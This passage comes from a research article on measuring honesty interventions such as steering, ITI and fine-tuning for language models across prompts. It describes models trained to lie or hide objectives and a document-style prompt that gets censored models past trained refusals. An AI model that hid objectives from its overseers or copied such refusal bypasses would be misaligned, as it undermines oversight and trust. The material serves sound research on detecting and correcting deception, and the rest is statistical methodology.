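| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 0.92 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.19 | 2.82 | 1.60 |

The training eliminated refusal when the model answered by choosing a letter, but hardly changed it in written answers. Corrigibility fell substantially in both formats, so training on letters can carry over to written answers. After training against short-sightedness, adding the short-sightedness vector raised the lettered score only from 0.00 to 0.01, but raised the written score from 0.92 to 6.00, compared with a rise from 1.65 to 4.38 in the untrained model. A researcher who looked only at the lettered scores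 would wrongly conclude that training had made the model immune to steering.

Panickssery and colleagues cite sycophancy as their example of training that fails to generalise to written answers. The copy trained toward sycophancy is a poor example, because it chose the sycophantic letter on only 44% of the test questions and so hadn't learned the behaviour. The copy trained against sycophancy did learn, and its written answers didn't change, although their score of 0.58 left little room to improve.

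"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" suggests that CAA generalises better than fine-tuning because it steers representations the model already has. The hallucination scores are consistent with this, because a vector built from answer letters improved written answers and training on the same letters did not. But the fine-tuning was not optimised, and in Raj's later test the hallucination vector did not improve written answers.

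### Steering models that follow instructions

Fine-tuning can also increase the gain from steering. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports results for LLaMA-7B and for two chat models that other groups made from it by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. The researchers built the truthful directions from one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The scores are true × informative.

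| Model | No steering | ITI | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 42.3% | 11.8 | 0.51 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.6 | 1.35 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 22.5 | 0.99 |

ITI's gain was about twice as large in Vicuna as in LLaMA, and almost three times as large in Alpaca as in LLaMA. This is synergy between instruction tuning and steering on both scales. The synergy also appears in the truth rate alone, which rose by 13.5 points in LLaMA, 33.9 in Alpaca and 33.0 in Vicuna.

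The instruction to be truthful in ITI's evaluation prompt may partly explain why steering helped Alpaca more than LLaMA. Without steering, Alpaca scored only 2 points higher than LLaMA, so its instruction tuning had done little to make it follow this instruction. When both models were steered, Alpaca scored 22.8 points higher. Steering might have helped Alpaca act on an instruction that LLaMA could not use. If so, Alpaca's extra gain from steering should shrink when the instruction is removed, which would be easy to test.

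ITI's prompt template could also have lowered the unsteered scores. Alpaca and Vicuna learned to answer requests in their own templates, while ITI's prompt labels questions and answers like a quiz. If the unfamiliar format lowered the two models' scores, some of the gain from steering may only restore what they would have scored with their usual templates.

The steering also changed the three models by different amounts. Li and colleagues measured how far it shifted each model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. It was 0.27 for LLaMA, 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. They found a separate set of directions for each model and tuned the strength for LLaMA to α = 20, but they don't report the strength for the other two in the main text. The larger shifts in Alpaca and Vicuna could therefore reflect a higher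 strength or a larger effect at the same strength. Dividing the published scores shows that steering also lowered Vicuna's informativeness from about 93% to 84%.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for truthfulness on 5% of TruthfulQA, alternating with ordinary web text because the model otherwise drifted far from its original behaviour. The training prompts contained only the questions, while the test prompt put the instruction and the trivia answers first. Fine-tuning raised true × informative from 30.5% to 36.1%, compared with 49.5% with demonstrations. Nearly all of that gap comes from informativeness, since the truth rates were close (47.1% after fine-tuning and 49.5% with demonstrations). Only about 77% of the fine-tuned model's answers were informative, compared with virtually all of the answers given with demonstrations.

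The mismatch between the training and test prompts could explain some of this. Training on bare questions may have changed how readily the model follows the instruction to decline when unsure. Training a version with the full evaluation prompt would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of the mismatch.

### Honesty training in censored models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and had not learned to tell particular lies. Casademunt and colleagues compared honesty fine-tuning with other methods on censored Chinese models, which had learned such lies. In each fine-tuning conversation, the model first gave an honest or deceptive answer. The user then asked, "Was your previous response fully honest and unbiased?", and the model learned to reply truthfully. None of the training data concerned the censored topics.

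A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Honesty system prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 TruthfulQA demonstrations | 66.1 | 25.8 |

The benefit of fine-tuning on general honesty carried over to a very different prompt, a single political question with no follow-up. That counts against a strong version of the claim that fine-tuned behaviour stays tied to its training prompts. But the ranking of the methods depends on the model. In the larger model, fine-tuning gained 9.2 points, no more than a system prompt did, and demonstrations gained 23.3. In the smaller model, fine-tuning gained 23.0 points, the system prompt 2.6 and demonstrations 8.6.

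Refusals explain part of the difference in the smaller model. Fine-tuning cut them from 17.6% of answers to 0.9%, while the system prompt doubled them to 35.4%. After fine-tuning, the average answer also mentioned 52% of the relevant facts, up from 14%. The share of answers with at least one false claim changed much less, falling from 45% to 37%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model saying more rather than making fewer false claims.

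The study never combines fine-tuning with a prompt, so the interaction is unknown. If the gains from fine-tuning and the system prompt were additive, Qwen3-32B would score about 61.5 with both, still below its score with demonstrations alone. There is some reason to expect that combining fine-tuning with demonstrations would gain less than the sum of their separate gains. Filling the context with unrelated chat gave most of the benefit of demonstrations, and training on Alpaca's data, an ordinary set of requests and answers, also made the models more truthful. If both methods work mainly by disrupting the censorship, using one would leave less for the other to disrupt.

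Disruption alone doesn't explain the benefit, because the content of the training answers also mattered. When Casademunt and colleagues kept the questions from the Alpaca data but replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, the benefit disappeared, even though the amount of training was similar. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. These comparisons used only the 10 development questions, but the control is valuable, and few studies of honesty training include it.

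### Is censorship tied to the chat format?

These models learned to censor through training, so they can also be used to test whether a trained behaviour weakens when the prompt no longer resembles the training data. Casademunt and colleagues removed the chat template and presented the question as part of a document. The document contains a refusal from a "censored Chinese AI", a remark that a more objective system would respond differently, and finally the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue.

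| Model | Ordinary chat | Document without chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 82.6 |

These are very large changes for a method that doesn't change the weights. With the document prompt, DeepSeek-R1 closed most of the gap to the uncensored reference model, GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 94.0. The document prompt puts the question outside the chat template, but it also gives the model a new role and practically tells it that the usual answer is censored. The gain therefore doesn't establish that the developers' training applies mainly inside the chat template. Putting the same words inside the template would show how much the template contributes.

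Two other conditions suggest that the chat format isn't the only factor. Having Qwen3-32B write the user's next message lowered its honesty score to 37.9, though if the censorship applied only to the assistant's turn, this should have avoided it. The score fell partly because the model often finished the user's message and then wrote another censored answer. Keeping the chat template and starting the assistant's answer with a rephrasing of the question raised the score to 53.4, a gain about half as large as the one from the document.

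Casademunt and colleagues also suggest that the models' censorship training may have less effect in conversations with many turns. That would help explain why even random chat in the context makes a model more honest. It would also mean that single-question tests exaggerate how censored the model is in a long conversation.

### Training models to admit deception

Honesty training can correct only the dishonesty that its prompts bring out. If a model gives the honest reply with probability p = σ(z), then raising z increases ln p at the rate 1 − p, so the training signal falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training on neutral questions that the model already answers honestly therefore teaches it almost nothing about honesty. Prompts that tempt the model to deceive give a stronger signal, but the model may then learn to be honest only under similar prompts.

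Early evidence suggests that the benefit of honesty fine-tuning can carry over to prompts unlike those used in training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit, when the user asks, that it answered a factual question wrongly. After training on 770 such examples, models also admitted to hidden objectives that a system prompt had given them in complex tasks, and did so almost every time when questioned over several turns. The training and test prompts had little in common except that both asked the model about its own conduct.

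The generalisation is fragile, though. In the original method, the researchers supplied the wrong answers. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* replaced them with the model's own errors, to stop the training from making the model less reliable on facts. This largely succeeded, but honesty improved much less than with the original method on new tests, including ones that pressed the model to conceal something. The dialogue had the same form in both versions, so a format mismatch can't explain the difference. The researchers looked for the cause but found little conclusive evidence.

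In Anthropic's 2025 study of deliberately dishonest models, similar training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training data, three of which involved models trained to lie. The researchers also tried to get the model to reserve a special section of its reply for honest statements. Training the model to use this section worked no better than giving it general honesty training and introducing the section only at test time. This is further evidence that honesty training can carry over to an unfamiliar prompt.

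How much such results mean depends on what the dishonest models had learned. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned only to give that reply to that question. Cooney and colleagues examined models that earlier researchers had trained to hold a secret belief about the user's gender, and gave them tasks unlike the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine word endings when translating into French. The earlier models acted on the supposed belief much less consistently than new models that Cooney and colleagues had trained. The earlier models had apparently learned something closer to a set of replies to particular prompts.

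A behaviour that shallow may also be easy to destroy. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that fine-tuning a model to reveal its deception can accidentally erase the deception. The method then seems to succeed, but the model answers honestly only because the deception is gone. Testing the model on the behaviour's usual prompts after the training would show whether the behaviour had been erased.

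Further training can change a model's test results even when the training content is false. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment in which researchers trained some mid-sized models on the models' own plausible but false reasoning, and others on true reasoning. The two usually had nearly identical effects on later tests. CAA's hallucination scores may reflect the same problem, since written answers got worse whichever letter the training favoured. The model before fine-tuning is therefore a weak baseline for honesty fine-tuning. A better one is a copy given the same amount of training in the same format, but on answers that don't favour honesty.

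## How to measure an intervention across prompts

Most studies so far have measured an intervention under a single prompt, and those that used two rarely had enough questions to estimate well how the prompt changes the intervention's effect. A better experiment tests a sample of prompts, each with and without the intervention, on the same questions.

### The crossed design

1. Define the population of prompts that the result should apply to.
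2. Draw templates from that population at random.
3. Divide the benchmark's questions into a tuning set and a test set. Use the tuning set to choose the intervention's settings and the baseline's prompt, with equal effort on each.
4. Run every sampled prompt with and without the intervention on all the test questions, with the same decoding settings and a judge that doesn't know which answers came from the modified model.
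5. Calculate the intervention effect under each prompt, and report the spread of these effects as well as their mean.

Defining the population of prompts is the hardest part. A researcher wants to average over incidental differences, such as "Q:" instead of "Question:", but not over differences that change the task, such as an instruction to abstain when unsure. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) treats a wording that adds a criterion as a different instrument, not another version of the same prompt. Instructions, demonstrations and answer formats should therefore be separate factors in the design, with each version run under every template.

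In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) shows how much one faulty wording can inflate the variance attributed to the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off early. If Messing had kept that wording and marked those responses wrong, the prompt's share would have risen to 70%.

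Testing every combination of an honesty instruction (present or absent), demonstrations (present or absent), ten templates and an intervention (on or off) takes 80 runs of the benchmark. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt sensitivity, reports that one run of an open model took about 5 to 15 minutes on a single GPU. At that speed, 80 runs would take about 7 to 20 hours. Long written answers would take more time and a paid judge would cost money, but the full design is feasible for many steering papers.

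A comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero is also worth including. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. If the procedure finds an effect there, something is wrong with the scoring or the statistics. For steering, a random vector of the same length as the honesty vector is another useful control, because it shows how much of the gain comes from merely disturbing the model.

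### The mixed-effects model

The results can then go into one statistical model. For question i under prompt j, with t = 1 if the intervention is on and 0 if it is off, the log-odds of a truthful answer are

log-odds = μ + qᵢ + pⱼ + t(β + bⱼ)

| Term | Meaning | What a researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The log-odds for an average question and prompt, without the intervention | Where the model starts |
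| qᵢ | How much easier or harder question i is than average | How much the questions differ |
| pⱼ | How much prompt j helps or hurts the unmodified model | How large prompt effects are compared with the intervention's |
| β | The average effect of the intervention | Whether the intervention usually helps |
| bⱼ | How far the effect under prompt j departs from β | How much the result depends on the prompt |

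The questions and prompts are random effects, which means the software treats them as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The conclusions can therefore extend to questions and prompts that nobody tested. If β is 0.8 and the bⱼ have a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect lies between about 0 and 1.6 under 95% of prompts. For a question that starts at 50%, the gain ranges from almost 0 to 33 percentage points.

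A negative correlation between pⱼ and bⱼ means that the intervention and the helpful prompts are substitutes. Plotting each prompt's gain against its baseline score would exaggerate the negative correlation, because a baseline that is too low by chance makes the gain look too large. The mixed model allows for that error.

An honesty instruction enters as a fixed effect because it is not randomly sampled. The added terms are γh + δht, where h is 1 if the instruction is present, and δ is the interaction between the instruction and the intervention, averaged over templates.

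The model also needs a term for how much the intervention's effect varies between questions. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of questions in the wrong direction, so this variation can be large. Without the term, the software treats ten templates applied to one question as ten separate pieces of evidence about the intervention. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a related mistake, known in psychology as the fixed-effect fallacy, in which an analysis ignores a source of random variation and credits it to something else. In lme4, a package for the programming language R, the model with this extra term is

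`correct ~ intervention + (1 + intervention | question) + (1 + intervention | prompt)`

with a binomial outcome. A further term, `(1 | question:prompt)`, allows a template to suit some questions better than others.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this family of models for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *New Report*, these models often give more precise estimates than simple averages but require more assumptions. They also separate accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Prompts need the same distinction because a result can describe either the ten templates in the experiment or all the templates they came from, and the error bar is wider for the latter.

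β is in log-odds. To get the intervention's effect in percentage points, a reader can use the fitted model to predict the probability of a truthful answer for every question and prompt, with and without the intervention, and average the differences.

### How many questions an interaction needs

With 817 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of one score is √(0.25/817), or 1.75 percentage points. An interaction combines four scores, so if each comes from a separate set of 817 questions, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, or 3.5 points. Its 95% interval is about ±7 points, so an interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

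Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. Adapted to an interaction, the number of questions per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the interaction to detect and V is the sum of the variances of a single answer in the four cells. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction of size δ (80% power). With V = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 3,100, nearly four times the size of TruthfulQA.

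Using the same questions in every cell reduces this number. For each question, calculate

dᵢ = (score with both − score with the prompt change only) − (score with the intervention only − score with neither)

and average over questions. A question that is hard in all four cells contributes zero, so differences in difficulty no longer add noise. If every pair of cells has the same correlation ρ across questions, the variance of dᵢ is V(1 − ρ).

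| Correlation between cells | Standard error with 817 questions | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 3,140 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 points | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 points | 940 |

Miller uses 0.5 as an illustrative correlation between two different models. A model and its steered version may well agree more than that, unless the steering is very strong. (Miller's own example concludes that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. The variance in that calculation, 1/9, should be 1/12 for the stated correlation, which brings the figure down to about 730.)

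Even so, under the same assumptions, measuring an interaction takes twice as many questions as measuring an intervention effect of the same size, and eight times as many if the interaction is half that size. Setting aside 200 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions for tuning raises the standard error in the third row from 2.5 to 2.8 points. With only 50 questions, as in the experiment that crossed CAA with system prompts, the standard error could be as high as 10 points.

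Part of the noise comes from sampling the answers, and a researcher can reduce it by averaging several answers to each question or by scoring the model's probabilities directly. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce this noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can make scores vary more between questions.

To support a claim that two effects add, a researcher has to set bounds in advance for what counts as a negligible interaction, then show that the interaction's whole confidence interval lies within them. Suppose the bounds are ±3 points and the researcher uses a 90% interval, as is usual for this test. With a correlation of 0.5, the researcher would need at least 1,500 questions, more than TruthfulQA contains, even if the measured interaction were zero.

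### Why more questions cannot replace more prompts

Those standard errors describe the particular prompts in the experiment. If the intervention's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 6 points, a result from one randomly chosen template will typically miss the average effect by about 6 points, however many questions the researcher asks. In a simplified form of Messing's projection formula, with N questions and T templates,

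variance of the mean effect = τ²/T + ω²/N + ε²/(NT)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the effect between templates, ω is its standard deviation between questions, and ε covers the remaining variation. N doesn't appear in the first term, so only adding templates can shrink it. Using ten templates instead of one reduces that part of the error from 6 points to 6/√10, or about 1.9 points.

The table adds the error from questions, assuming scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between scores with and without the intervention. Each pair is one question answered under both conditions.

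| Templates | Questions per template | Total pairs | Standard error of the mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 817 | 817 | 6.2 points |
| 1 | 8,170 | 8,170 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | About 82, all different | 817 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | The same 817 | 8,170 | 2.0 to 2.6 points |
| 50 | About 16, all different | 817 | 1.9 points |

Dividing the benchmark's questions at random among ten templates (third row) cuts the error by more than half compared with the first row and takes no more compute. Running all 817 questions under all ten templates reduces the error further only if the intervention's effect on a given question differs between templates, but it gives a much better estimate for each template separately.

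Larger samples can make the usual error bar more misleading, because it shrinks around the wrong value. Messing showed this on 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers. Once the sample reached 2,000, a nominal 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Messing varied the judge as well as the prompt, so the prompt did not cause all of the error. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't solve the problem either. In Kishore's simulated ratings, five reruns of one configuration raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

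Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for a more stable estimate of how much prompts differ. That is enough to average over wordings, but the spread remains uncertain. If ten wordings give a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 11. Because of this uncertainty, the 95% interval around the mean effect should be ±4.3 points instead of the ±3.7 obtained from 1.96 standard errors.

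How often an intervention lowers the score depends on the spread of its effects across templates as well as the mean. If the effects are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 6, the intervention would lower the score under about one template in twenty. The standard deviation of the measured effects overstates the true spread because it also includes sampling noise. With 82 questions per template, a true standard deviation of 6 would come out as about 8. The mixed model estimates the true spread separately from the sampling noise.

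### Estimating many prompts cheaply

A complete test of 100 templates on TruthfulQA, with and without an intervention, takes 163,400 answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which collects a minority of the answers in a test and estimates how likely the rest are to be correct. In its simplest form, it models the log-odds of a correct answer as the prompt's quality minus the question's difficulty. Each answer therefore helps predict the others with the same prompt or the same question. To decide which answer to collect next, the method picks one of the prompts with the fewest answers so far, then one of the least-used questions. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. It needed the fewest answers to estimate the median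 score and more to estimate the extremes.

PromptEval estimates scores, so to measure an intervention, a researcher has to estimate each template's score with and without it, then subtract the two before looking at the distribution. Comparing only the two score distributions can hide the intervention's effects. If three templates score 40, 50 and 60 without steering, and 60, 50 and 40 with it, the distributions are identical, even though steering gained 20 points under one template and lost 20 under another. Running every selected cell in both conditions would help, because the noise from question difficulty then largely cancels.

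Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) work out in *ReliableEval* how many prompts an evaluation needs. They run one reference model on 100 versions of the prompt, then find the smallest random subset that would usually reproduce the mean and variance of the scores. They suggest allowing an error of at most one percentage point with at least 90% probability. The required number depended on both the benchmark and the model, though the number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper bound for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. For an honesty intervention, a pilot would have to measure variation in the intervention's effect rather than in the score. A small model would be a useful guide only if the intervention works in it.

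The more recent *N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) uses the PromptEval data, which cover 15 models and 57 subjects, to test methods that estimate a missing distribution of scores from those of similar models and subjects. Using these methods to measure interventions is risky. The unmodified model is the obvious source for predicting the steered model's scores, but if steering changes how the model responds to different prompts, the prediction will hide that interaction, which the experiment is meant to find.

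The Python library *evalci* (2026) can handle the ordinary calculations. It compares models question by question and accounts for repeated answers to the same question. Researchers still need to choose the prompts well.

### Fair baselines

Researchers should tune a prompted baseline and an intervention on the same questions, using the same number of model answers. For example, they could try 20 system prompts on 100 questions and 20 combinations of steering layer and strength on the same 100. They should also search for a prompt specifically for the steered model, because Voronov and colleagues found, for other methods, that the best template for one is often not the best for another. Fine-tuning uses computation for training that a prompt search doesn't, so researchers should report that computation separately.

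The search for a good prompt can be automated. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes several programs that do this, including one that screens many candidates on small batches of questions and retests the best ones on larger batches. Beating a prompt found this way is a much harder test of an intervention than beating a single sentence asking for honesty.

The winner of any search looks better on the tuning questions than it is. Messing gives the expected inflation in its score as the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for K = 10. If ten prompts are equally good and the researcher tries each on the same 100 questions, the best one will seem about 5 points better than it is (assuming scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.5). The same applies to the best of ten steering strengths. Testing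 the winning prompt and steering strength on new questions removes this bias.

A search may miss the best prompt even if the chosen prompt is then tested on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of evaluation runs, even with 200 examples. This matters little if the leading prompts are almost equally good, but it matters more if a small tuning set leads the researcher to pick a weak baseline. When the final comparison is close, it is therefore worth repeating the whole search on different tuning questions.

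### Choices that change the answer

Even a well-run experiment gives more than one result, because the people who use it want to know different things. In the earlier invented example, the plain model scored 30 on bare questions and 50 with an honesty instruction, while the steered model scored 45 and 55.

| Comparison | Result | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on or off, bare questions | +15 | A researcher studying what the vector does |
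| Best steered score against best plain score | +5 | A developer who can use both steering and a prompt |
| Steering alone against the instruction alone | −5 | A developer who has to choose between them |

Researchers must also choose whether to keep steering strength fixed or retune it for each prompt. Suppose a strength tuned on bare questions gains 13 points there and 2 points with demonstrations, but a weaker setting would gain 5 points with demonstrations. The interaction is −11 points with the strength fixed and −8 with it retuned. A fixed strength is right for a company whose customers write their own system prompts, because the company can't retune for each customer. Retuning is better for finding out whether steering and demonstrations provide the same benefit, since it removes the part of the interaction caused by steering too strongly. ITI's original test with demonstrations used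 a fixed strength, so its interaction of −11.1 points is the kind of measurement the company needs.

The remaining choice is how to combine the effects under different prompts. Someone comparing methods for general use would probably want the plain mean, but the operator of a particular product would want to weight each effect by how often that kind of prompt occurs. For example, an intervention might gain 15 points on bare questions, gain 5 with an instruction and lose 3 with long demonstrations, which gives a mean of 5.7 points. If 70% of a product's traffic has long demonstrations, 25% has the instruction and 5% is bare questions, the weighted average is −0.1, and the intervention isn't worth deploying there.

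A safety team may care most about the worst case, which could be either the prompt with the lowest steered score or the prompt with the lowest effect. The first shows how dishonest the system can still be, and the second, which can be a different prompt, shows where the intervention does harm. The minimum also tends to fall as researchers test more prompts, so it isn't fair to compare minimums between studies that used different numbers of prompts. A low percentile avoids this problem. Polo and colleagues suggest the 5th percentile of scores for users unfamiliar with prompting, the median for typical performance, and the 95th percentile for what an expert could achieve.

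### If a deployed system has only one prompt

A developer whose product has one system prompt can mostly ignore other prompts when deciding whether to use an intervention. The best test is to run the intervention under that prompt with as many questions as possible, rather than average over 100 templates that the product will never use. Variation between templates then does not add to the error.

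Few products control all the text around a question. Users make typing errors, phrase the same request in different ways and refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. Romanou and colleagues altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, without changing the correct answers. The most damaging change to individual words, such as a typing error or a split word, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5, two leading models of 2025. These are changes in scores, and nobody has shown that the effect of an honesty intervention varies as much. Still, the evaluation prompt varies with the user's message even when the system prompt is fixed, so a fair test would keep the system prompt constant and sample from the messages that users actually send. Developers also revise their system prompts, and each revision could change what the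 intervention does.

The objection is weakest for published research, because its readers all have their own prompts. If a paper tests ten templates and finds a mean effect of 10 points with a standard deviation of 6, a reader with an eleventh template from the same population can expect an effect between about −4 and 24 points. That range is wide enough to justify a new test before deployment. A reader can't calculate such a range from a paper that tests only one template.
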